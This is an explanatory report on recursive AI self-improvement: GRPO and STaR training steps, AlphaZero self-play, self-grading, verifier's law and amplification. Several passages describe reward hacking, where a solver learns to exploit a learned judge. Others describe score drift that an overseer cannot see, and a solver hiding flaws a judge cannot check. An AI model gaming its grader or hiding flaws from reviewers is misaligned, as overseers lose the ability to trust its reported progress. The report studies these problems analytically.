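# Self-verification and self-generated training data as the route to recursive AI improvement

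## How a model is trained on work it has graded itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing its next improvements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion", made decades before any system could attempt it. Their survey of 1,250 recent papers also shows how much of it has become ordinary engineering. Language models now write some of their own training data and, in some experiments, grade their own work.

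Some researchers expect the process to sustain itself once a model can reliably grade its own answers and set its own exercises. Their main example is the game-playing program that became superhuman by playing against itself. Others hold that a system can improve only as far as outside checks can verify its work, or that progress depends mainly on other inputs, such as computing power. Much of the disagreement is about what happens in a single round of training.

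### One training step

A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question. It answers by drawing one at random from that distribution, which is why asking the same question twice can produce different replies. If the correct answers have a total probability of 0.25, the model gets the question right about one time in four.

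In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a verifier scores them. The verifier can be a program, a proof checker, a trained model or the answering model itself. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded answers more likely. The model isn't shown any better answers than its own, so the only new information it gets comes from the questions and the rewards.

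*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the AI company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used version of this step called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Suppose the model answers one math question 16 times and gets 4 answers right. A checker gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the group's average is 0.25. In the simplest form of the method, the software subtracts that average from every reward, which gives each right answer an "advantage" of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the advantage as how much better an answer is than the average of its peers. For each answer, the software works out which change to the weights would make that answer more probable, multiplies the change by the advantage, and adds up the results. The combined change makes the four right answers more probable and the twelve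 wrong ones less probable.

The subtraction reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. It also gives correct answers more weight on problems the model rarely solves. If 12 of the 16 answers had been right, each would have earned only +0.25, and each of the four wrong answers would have received −0.75. However, the same number applies to every token of an answer, so a muddled step inside a correct solution gets the same +0.75 as the step that solved the problem.

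If all 16 answers are right, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is again 0. Either way the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how the strength of the lesson depends on the split. With k right answers out of G, the spread of the rewards (their standard deviation) is

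σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

which is 0.43 for 4 out of 16, peaks at 0.5 for an even split and vanishes when the answers all get the same mark. Under plain subtraction the size of the update is proportional to σ². DeepSeek's version also divides each advantage by σ, and the update is then proportional to σ itself. The choice matters for hard questions. By these formulas, other things equal, a question the model gets right once in 16 tries moves the weights about a quarter as far as an evenly split question under plain subtraction, and about half as far with the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats that extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias and drops the division.

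Groups without any contrast are common. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the same calculation to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for one model of 8 billion parameters, and estimated that 32% of the problems would yield no signal with 16 answers each. More attempts help only up to a point, since that model failed 4.0% of the problems in all 64 recorded tries and solved 7.2% every time. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, in *DAPO* (2025), discarded such questions and sampled others until each batch was full of questions with mixed results. They also found that the number of questions with a perfect score kept rising during training. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and a long-running loop needs a supply of problems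 that the model solves only some of the time.

### Filtering and retraining

An older, simpler version of this step discards the bad answers and trains on the rest. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with a pretrained model, a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it (trained it further on those texts), and used the new model to produce the next batch. They repeated this until scores stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5%, about level with the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly.

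In the example above, this procedure would keep the 4 right answers and drop the other 12. Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing subtracted, so the model learns only from its right answers. As with reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and the loop stalled on them. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answers to those problems, had it write reasoning that led to them, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint.

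The correct answers used in STaR came from an existing dataset, so the model did not grade itself, despite the "self-taught" in the method's name. STaR also filtered only on the final answer. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a blind guess with worthless reasoning would pass one time in five.

When the answers are sampled also matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on filtered answers drawn once from the starting model with training on filtered answers drawn continually from the current model. The two methods did about equally well early on, but continual sampling finished well ahead. Fresh answers reflect what the model can do now, including mistakes it did not make before.

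Expert iteration adds a procedure that produces better output than the model does alone, whereas filtering can only select from what the model already produces. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow search through possible continuations of a game, the expert. The apprentice plays games against itself to generate positions. The expert analyzes each position and picks a move, and a new apprentice trains to predict those moves without searching. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search toward promising lines, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

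Anthony and colleagues tested their method on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite edges. A search guided by the trained network beat the same search without it in 97% of games, while doubling the amount of unguided search won only 56%. They also found that the new apprentice in each round can get no better than the expert it copies, so the distance between the two limits the gain. For a language model that learns by filtering, the corresponding quantity is the generator–verifier gap, the rise in average quality from using a verifier's scores to choose which answers to keep.

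### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known example of this kind of loop. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games, and trained a separate copy for each game. Each copy started with random weights, so it played randomly at first.

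The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move and a value that estimates how the game will end. Before every move, the program searches by running many short simulations from the current position, favoring moves that it has rarely tried, that have led to good values, or that the network rates highly. The moves it simulates most are usually better than the network's first choice, because the search has followed their consequences under the exact rules. The 2019 review *Reinforcement Learning Applications* describes the search in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as an operator that turns the network's raw move probabilities into stronger ones.

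The search chooses the moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules then score the final position: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Each position from the game becomes a training example with two targets, combined in one quantity that training makes as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p

Here v is the network's value for the position and z is the actual result, so the first term pulls the network's estimates toward actual results. In the second term, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for those of the search, so the network learns to favor the same moves without searching. A further small term keeps the weights from growing large. The updated network guides the next searches, which therefore produce better targets.

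AlphaZero always plays against its own latest version, so its opponent improves as it does. The earlier AlphaGo Zero generated games with its best version so far and replaced that version only when a new one beat it by a set margin. In both designs, the two players are about equally strong throughout training, so the result of each game is uncertain. A group of 16 answers is useful for training under the same condition, when the result is uncertain.

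DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games for AlphaZero and only 64 to train its networks on them. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and the finished program lost none of the 100 games they then played.

The game itself provided much of this. Its rules are exact, so the search can look ahead without error. The result of a finished game is certain, and style of play cannot change how it is scored. The supply of new positions is practically unlimited; the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. The program also always has an evenly matched opponent, because it can play against a copy of itself. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) adds that anyone can replay a recorded line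 of moves and confirm that it leads to the recorded position. No set of rules provides any of this for a legal argument or a research plan.

### Proposer, solver and judge

Outside games, a training loop needs a proposer to write the tasks, a solver to answer them and a judge to score the answers. One model may fill all three roles, and systems differ mainly in how many roles they still leave to people or ordinary software.

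| Loop | Proposer | Solver | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The game and a copy of the player | Network with search | Rules of the game |
| STaR | Existing question sets | The model | Answer key |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Existing math, coding and logic problems | The model | Answer key, compiler and tests |
| Absolute Zero | The model | The model | Program execution |
| Closed loop | The model | The model | The model |

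DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained in part with GRPO, generating 16 answers to each question. In Absolute Zero, one of several self-play systems that Molfetta and colleagues review, a single model writes and solves tasks that a computer can check by running code. A closed loop is training in which every reward and label comes from the model itself, though some researchers use looser definitions. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the changes, even if a proof checker does. Similarly, in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a system as self-improving if it runs without continuing human annotation and each round builds on the last, even if it uses separate verifiers and teacher models.

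An outside check is a verdict that does not come from the model being trained, such as the result of running code, a proof checker's ruling, a game result or a measurement. In self-grading, the model that produced the answer also scores it. The training step treats both kinds of score alike, so it cannot detect a wrong grade. In the earlier example of 16 answers, suppose that 8 of the 12 wrong ones share the same plausible mistake. A model that judges its own work may well find that mistake convincing, mark those 8 as correct and reject the rest, including the 4 right answers. The average reward is then 0.5, so the 8 mistaken answers each receive +0.5 and the right ones −0.5, and the step makes the model more likely to repeat its error. Molfetta and colleagues argue more generally that when a learner helps to make its own supervision, the quality of that supervision stays tied to the learner's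 current errors.

A separately trained judge avoids some of this but can be vulnerable to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that learned scoring models had this problem, so DeepSeek's researchers rewarded reasoning with fixed rules, matching final answers and running code against tests. They did use learned scoring models for helpfulness and safety, which fixed rules could not judge. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with signals higher in the ranking. This is their reading of a young literature, most of it from 2026, and not a controlled comparison.

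AlphaZero also grades its own work. Its search relies on the network's estimates of how good each position is, and early in training those estimates are nearly worthless. They improve because the rules determine the result of every game, and training moves the estimates toward that result. The comparison between games and language models depends on whether a language model's judgment can become reliable without such results, or with only occasional ones.

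This report examines the claim that a language model able to grade its own answers reliably and write its own training tasks would have, for open-ended work, what AlphaZero had for chess, and that its improvement would be self-sustaining from then on. Improvement is self-sustaining here when most of a system's further gains come from tasks, answers and grades it generates, and each round of gains leaves it able to produce another. This sense is close to Schaul's (2024). *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* places the tipping point where the system itself, rather than human data, labels or preferences, drives most of its improvement.

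## The case that reliable self-grading makes improvement self-sustaining

The idea that a machine must be able to check its own work is older than language models. In the short essay *Verification, The Key to AI*, Richard Sutton (2001), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the principle that an AI system's knowledge can grow and stay sound only as far as the system "can verify that knowledge itself." If the system can't tell whether it is right, a person has to, and the system can't outgrow what people can monitor.

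Sutton was criticizing the hand-built databases of the time, which stored facts such as "birds have wings" but could not test them. Chess had already shown the weakness of that approach. Early chess programs followed handwritten rules about what to play in each kind of position, and the rules interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. Programs that searched through the consequences of their moves soon overtook them. Even Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, scored positions with a formula that people had tuned and the machine never assessed. Sutton thought more highly of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that assessed and improved its own scoring, as AlphaZero later did for chess.

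Sutton's principle only limits what a system can know to what it can verify. The modern claim that reliable verification leads to continuing growth needs its own arguments. Sutton also used "itself" to mean that a system had to verify its knowledge without people, though it could still consult the world. In a companion note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) explained that verifying the sentence "there is a book on the table" involves what one sees and feels when picking the book up. A language model that rereads its own answer and approves it has not checked the answer against anything outside itself.

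David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper on self-play, is one of Sutton's key students, according to an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Silver co-founded a start-up that aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing programs. The company is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

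### Turning search into training data

The best-known version of the argument as applied to language models is a January 2025 forum comment by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. OpenAI had recently released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and announced a stronger successor, o3. Branwen suggested that much of the point of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

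Suppose a model writes the equivalent of fifty pages on a hard problem, most of them false starts, before reaching the right answer. A person or program cuts out the dead ends and leaves two clean pages. The next model trains on those two pages, along with many others like them, and becomes more likely to take the productive route from the start. With the same fifty pages to work in, it can solve problems that were too hard for its predecessor. Its solutions, cleaned up in the same way, train the model after that. This is expert iteration, the method Anthony and colleagues used for Hex, with long written reasoning in place of a search through moves.

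A company could instead keep its current model and let it search for longer. Branwen expected this to disappoint because of an experiment with AlphaZero. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of the program on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured their strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Jones then took individual networks trained on the largest board and varied how many positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512. Strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then flattening, because a network with poor judgment gains little from examining more positions.

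Training improved play more durably. Over the range where it helped, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Training and search during play could also substitute for each other, with ten times more training replacing about 15 times more search. A model that has learned from the results of search therefore needs less of it to play equally well.

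The analogy leaves out two limits that also appear in Jones's curves. Each training run flattened too, and overall strength kept rising only because Jones moved to larger networks and longer runs. Harder versions of the game, played on larger boards, also had a longer flat stretch at the beginning. With each step in board size, the computation needed to improve on random play went up fourfold, and the computation needed for perfect play went up sevenfold. Going from a 5×5 board to a 9×9 board therefore multiplied the first by about 250 and the second by about 2,400. A system training on an open-ended task might stay on the initial flat stretch for a long time.

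Branwen compared OpenAI's successive models to the ratings of DeepMind's Go programs, which kept climbing. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the figures in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for that earlier version. With its search switched off, the finished network still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The network had learned much of what the search had discovered and could use it with very little computation.

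Ord thinks language models might improve step by step in the same way, and that this would arguably count as recursive self-improvement. But he cautions that progress might level off early, each step might take too long, or each new model might have to be much larger than the last. AlphaGo Zero stopped after those 40 days, when its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting its own search.

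Branwen wondered whether OpenAI's staff believed they had crossed the "last threshold of criticality". The phrase comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction sustains itself once each split atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. The same arithmetic applies to training rounds. Say the first round adds a gain g, and every later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total approaches

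g / (1 − r)

so a first gain of 10 points leads to a total of 20 when r is 0.5, and 100 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. A run of impressive gains is compatible with either case, which is why a steep curve over three or four models can't show that the threshold has been crossed.

Branwen didn't claim that it had been. The comment was meant to explain why people at OpenAI sounded so optimistic, and Branwen added that the company had not built artificial general intelligence and was not about to. Branwen proposed testing for far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks very unlike those used in training. Without it, training models to reason might raise scores once, after which progress would return to its usual pace. In later comments, Branwen expected the method to level off in fields with no equivalent of the rules of Go, and thought OpenAI was probably wrong about how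 far it would generalize. But sufficiently varied training might suddenly produce broad ability, as it had in earlier language models, and complete mastery of math and coding would matter enormously even if nothing else improved.

Branwen's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* explains how a model can learn from text that another model wrote. Such text can store the results of computation. Everything in a chess program's games follows from the rules of chess, but a language model trained on them can learn to play decently without searching, because the program has already done the search. Text can also store the results of selection, so a model trained on the best of many answers learns to do in one try what previously took many. This removes random errors, which a model makes on only some tries. Systematic errors, which it makes nearly every time, are harder to remove. Branwen says AlphaZero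 could fix its systematic errors because it had the game tree, which it could consult just by using more computation.

When a math problem has a known answer, it is easy to tell which attempts succeeded. Essays and research plans have no answer key, so the improvement loop can continue only if the model can grade its own attempts and tell which are worth keeping.

### Schaul's closed system

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats the question more generally in a 2024 position paper. He imagines an agent learning inside a system that nothing enters or leaves. An observer outside measures how well the agent is doing but can't pass the measurements in, so the agent has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function or another model that scores its output. Schaul compares this to a circle of philosophers who deliberate undisturbed for thousands of years, and argues that such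 a system can improve far beyond its starting knowledge if it meets three conditions.

Schaul's feedback condition is that the internal score must contain enough information to learn from and keep matching what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct behavior that scores badly, but it can't correct the score. Coverage means that the agent, which now produces its own training data, must keep that data varied wherever the observer cares about performance. A perfect judge doesn't guarantee this, since it can only rank what the agent tries, and the agent may never try the best option. Scale means enough computing power and memory. Schaul sets it aside as a problem that time may solve, although some critics of the whole view think it is the main obstacle.

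Schaul's example is a hypothetical system for proving theorems. It contains a proof checker, a list of conjectures, and an initially empty store of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). The agent earns +1 for each new proof of a listed conjecture that passes the checker. It can also invent lemmas, prove them and add them to the store. Over time it learns which lemmas are reusable, proves a growing share of the conjectures, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Schaul uses the example to show how an agent could get that far by building on its own results, with no new material from outside.

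The example depends heavily on the proof checker, as Schaul acknowledges. The checker is part of the imagined system, but its verdicts don't come from the agent, so the model does not supply every reward. For language in general, Schaul found that no existing training signal was good enough. Predicting the next word grounds a model in real text but doesn't measure how useful its answers are, while human preferences reflect usefulness but require people to stay involved. A scoring model trained on stored preferences can run without people, but the agent can learn to exploit it, and it is weak on unfamiliar material.

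Schaul proposes using many narrow "language games" instead of a universal judge. Each game is a set of rules, written as code, for an exchange between one or more players, with a score for each player at the end. Examples include debates, negotiations, and contests in which one player tries to talk another into breaking its rules. It is much easier to write a dependable score for one such game than for good thinking in general. An outer process then decides which games the agent plays. Not every game has to be well designed, and the process can let the agent play a game for a while before deciding whether the practice helped.

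This makes the judge's job easier, but a person or system still has to do the judging. A narrow game can reward a trick that works only in that game, and the outer process must detect when this happens. Schaul also considers letting the agent write its own games and choose among them, which would make it both proposer and solver. He concedes that this larger game has no well-defined score, and leaves open whether a substitute, such as how fast the agent is learning, would keep the system varied and on course.

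Schaul worries most about drift. The internal score may match the observer's wishes at first but diverge from them later, as the agent finds unanticipated ways to raise the score. Nothing inside the system would reveal the change, because the score would still be going up. Schaul advises anyone who builds such a system to stop treating it as closed, inspect it continually and step in when necessary.

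### Keeping the judge ahead of the solver

A fixed judge will eventually be given work that it can't assess. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way for judge and solver to improve together by generalizing the cycle that trained AlphaGo Zero. The first step, amplification, consults a network many times, as AlphaGo Zero's search does, to get a better decision than the network's first choice. The second step, distillation, trains the network to reach that decision directly.

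Outside games, the equivalent of search could be dividing a question into parts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Judging by results would take ten years per data point, and one quick opinion from a model might be poor. A person could instead ask several copies of the model about construction costs, likely breakdowns and which passengers each design would serve badly, and then weigh the answers. A new model learns to give the combined verdict in one step. The person then repeats the process with copies of the new model, which answer the smaller questions better.

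Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the one copy can still learn from them. Their joint result can also serve as a reward, and Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use it that way. The solver would then answer in one pass, while the judge would use many passes to check the answer piece by piece. Because the solver and the judge are the same model, any improvement in that model improves both.

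Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small computational tasks. In one, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling up to 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after, for example, 40 shuffles. A helper program divides this into two questions: where the item is after 20 shuffles, and where an item starting from there is after 20 more. The model answers both, and the second answer becomes its training target for the original question. On all five tasks, it learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answered examples.

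These tasks were favorable to the method. The helper program that stood in for the person always divided the question correctly, and it looked up the true answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends one item. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can divide up realistic problems. Errors also build up. If two answers are each 95% reliable and their errors are independent, a conclusion that needs both is about 90% reliable.

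The method as published also keeps a person in charge, because nothing else defines a good answer. Which transit design is better depends partly on how to weigh one group's convenience against the burden on another, and the model is supposed to learn such judgments from how the person combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues thought that a sufficiently capable model might eventually take over some of the coordination. The rules of Go determine a winner even when both players are terrible, and in the discussion below the 2017 post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general.

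In *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario published in April 2025, amplification and distillation have worked for years on math and coding problems with clear answers. By March 2027, models are good enough at judging "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, for the same method to begin improving them at many other tasks. The scenario clearly states what holders of this view expect, but it offers no evidence that judgment improves in this way.

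### What has to be true

The argument depends on seven premises, and experiments can test each of them.

1. A model can pick out its better answers. The generator–verifier gap has to be positive even on problems that the model seldom solves, and the model has to recognize mistakes that it makes consistently.
2. The judge improves along with the solver. If the gap narrows with every round, so do the gains, and the total approaches a ceiling.
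3. The score stays honest under pressure. A solver trained on a score will find whatever raises it, so the score must still track quality after thousands of updates.
4. Training captures what the extra computation found. The new model has to solve problems that were beyond the old one, and a model that only reaches the same answers faster doesn't qualify.
5. The system keeps finding useful tasks. They have to be varied, and hard enough that the model fails some of the time but not always.
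6. Gains on checkable tasks carry over to others. This is Branwen's test of far transfer, and it matters less if self-grading turns out to work well on the other tasks directly.
7. Nothing else runs out first. Each round needs computing power, and possibly experiments and data from the outside world, at a price that the next gain justifies.

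## The case that outside checks or other inputs set the limit

Two groups of critics doubt this argument. The first argues that a model can't grade itself well enough to keep improving, so progress will continue only where a program, a measurement or a customer can show whether the work succeeded. The second argues that even perfect grading would leave the main constraints in place, because people still choose the goals and supply the computing power and the experiments.

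### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of the first view is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Many tasks take far less effort to check than to do. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do, and some are harder to check. For example, it is easy to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people in general.

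Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training. Three tasks score roughly as follows:

| Property | Sudoku | Web application with tests | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, though people may disagree about the design | Partly, since people value health, weight and pleasure differently |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Yes | Seconds or minutes | No, years |
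| Scale: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since each diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise: the verdict closely tracks quality | Yes | Depends on what the tests cover | No, since people differ and often stray from diets |
| Graded reward: solutions are easy to rank | No, a grid is right or wrong | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes, for example by blood pressure |

Testing a diet gives a graded reward, which checking a single Sudoku does not, but the diet is still a terrible training task. If a model gave 16 answers to one question, as in the earlier example, testing them would take 16 clinical trials for a single adjustment of the weights. The Sudoku's lack of a graded reward matters much less, because averaging the results of many puzzles produces a graded score. Wei's explanation is that a network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step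 carries a lot of information.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties, and Wei says a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. The record therefore supports the claim that AI masters checkable tasks, but it offers little evidence about tasks that are hard to check, because researchers rarely measured them.

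Preparation can make a task checkable, as an answer key does for a competition math problem and a good set of test cases does for a coding exercise. Once these exist, a computer can grade any number of attempts. Sometimes preparation helps less. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would let a computer check many answers but not all.

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim explains why such preparation is hard to replace. Without an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. A model can write its own aids, such as test cases based on a description of what a program should do, but those may contain the same misunderstanding as the program. If models learn to write trustworthy tests for new kinds of work, however, verifier's law would hold and improvement could still sustain itself.

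Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a similar rule in *Verifiability* in November 2025. Older software automated jobs whose steps people could specify, such as bookkeeping. Karpathy argues that neural networks automate jobs whose results people can verify, because a model can practice them. The practice environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient enough for many attempts; and rewardable by an automatic process.

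Wei's list doesn't include resetting, a condition that much important work doesn't meet. A company can't launch the same product twice in an untouched market, and a diplomat can't rerun a negotiation. Karpathy says developers have to rely on imitation for such tasks or hope that skills carry over from other training. That would explain why models are superb at math and code but weaker at strategy. Karpathy also counts maximizing the time people spend watching videos as a verifiable task. A platform can measure viewing time perfectly, but increasing it may not make viewers better off.

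### Rewards grounded in the world

Silver and Sutton, who are closely associated with self-play and self-verification, also hold that the final judgement of a model's output should come from outside the model. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they contrast grounded rewards with what they call human prejudgement, as when an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it. A grounded reward measures a consequence, such as whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty. People can therefore supply grounded rewards, provided that they report what happened.

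Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits a model's performance, because the model can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Inherited ideas also limit it. A model trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and one trained on thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained events by spirits. People moved past these ideas by making predictions and testing them. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that never does this becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The warning also applies to a language model that grades its own work, since it learned most of its standards from human text.

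In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton are extremely optimistic about AI that learns from its own experience, provided its rewards are grounded in measurements of the world, such as costs, error rates, exam results and energy use. A learned reward function could choose the measurements relevant to a user's goal, and the user's occasional feedback would correct the choice. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might choose heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Their example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

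AlphaProof had a fast checker, but many of the other signals arrive slowly. A student's exam may be months away, and a climate policy takes years to show up in measurements of carbon dioxide. Grounding a reward in such signals can therefore make verification slower than Wei's law requires. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn to predict the consequences of its actions, plan with those predictions, and correct them as real results come in. AlphaZero corrected its estimates of positions in a similar way, but it could finish a game and do so almost at once.

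In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) imagines a data center full of automated AI researchers with little connection to the rest of the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed expects the isolated researchers to raise their benchmark scores and mistake the gains for general ability.

Reed argues that coding is unusual because the work itself consists of text. For most jobs, the available text describes the work without recording the steps, so training on it resembles training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Learning more from each example won't help if there are no relevant examples. Simulation won't supply them either, because some information, such as how customers will respond to a product they have never seen, doesn't exist until people act. Reed borrows this point from the economist Friedrich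 Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge that no central planner could collect.

One reply is that the researchers could build a system that learns very quickly once it leaves the data center. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This doubt is plausible, but Reed presents parts of the case as guesswork. The argument also leaves open how much contact with the world such a system would need, and a small amount might be enough.

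### Whether a model can judge past what it knows

Branwen's suggestion that each reasoning model could produce training data for the next drew the same objection. In the discussion under *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 forum post, another commenter asked where the feedback would come from for a task such as summarizing a book, which has no equivalent of a final score.

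One participant proposed scoring a summary by how easily a reader could reconstruct the book from it. This score might favor a summary packed with names and dates over one that explains the argument. For math, the same participant suggested having a second model judge whether each step was likely to lead to a correct answer. The commenter asked who would decide what was likely, and argued that if a model decides, "you don't get the recursive self-improvement past what that model knows."

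The commenter also suspected that o1 had learned from questions and answers written by people. In that case, further progress would require people to write and answer ever harder questions, and training would stall when they no longer could. A proof checker avoids this limit because it can confirm a proof of something nobody has proved before. Branwen noted in the same discussion that a proof checker can't distinguish a valuable new theorem from a worthless one.

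The objection is too broad as a general rule. Someone who knows only how to multiply can discover, without consulting anyone, that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying pairs of numbers until one pair gives that product. The objection is more convincing when the model's standard for a good answer is wrong, because more searching will then produce more answers with the same mistake.

Factoring is also easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people generalize too freely from such cases. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take much longer to solve than to check. But NP contains only problems with easy checks, so this belief gives no reason to expect easy checks elsewhere.

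In the post's counterexample, producing something is easier than checking it. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial, because the program can just print a word and end. But no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will halt.

In a reply, one reader argued that a judge seldom needs to handle arbitrary cases. If someone submits a program whose behavior is unclear, the judge can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Likewise, a person who asked for a pile of sand over six inches tall and got one of 6.000001 inches could ask for more sand. People delegate work this way all the time.

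The post's writer answered that the strategy fails against an adversary, who will look for work that seems clear but hides a flaw. Writing a secure program, for example, takes less work than confirming that someone else's program is secure, because the verifier has to consider every possible attack. The reader replied that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a second AI system could search for flaws and the judge could confirm them. In a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behavior, the reader had found that laypeople could easily recognize the tricks once shown them. The writer was unconvinced, since people would also fail to notice flaws too subtle to confirm.

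Training can put a judge in this position even if nobody means to deceive it, because the solver learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. A judge that rejects everything it can't follow would be harder to fool, but the solver would get no reward for ideas beyond the judge's understanding. Silver and Sutton describe the same limit for human raters. Systems that search for flaws might raise this limit, and so might dividing a hard check into easier ones, as Christiano and colleagues proposed.

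### Goals, computing power and experiments

Other critics think the debate over judges overlooks a larger constraint, the continued need for people. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) grants that models now generate training data, debug their successors' training code and rank outputs, but says that people still select the objectives, curate the data and validate the results. Pickering calls this assisted optimization, and reserves "self-improvement" for a system that would set its own objectives, run its own training and judge the results without external validation.

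Pickering overstates the case in saying that current systems do none of these things. Chen and colleagues describe a system that ran four rounds of further training on a language model over several weeks. It chose the data and methods and decided which changes to keep, without human intervention. People set its goal, but that doesn't necessarily limit the gains. People also defined checkmate, and AlphaZero still became better at chess than any human. Supporters of the second view have to show that the human contribution holds the process back.

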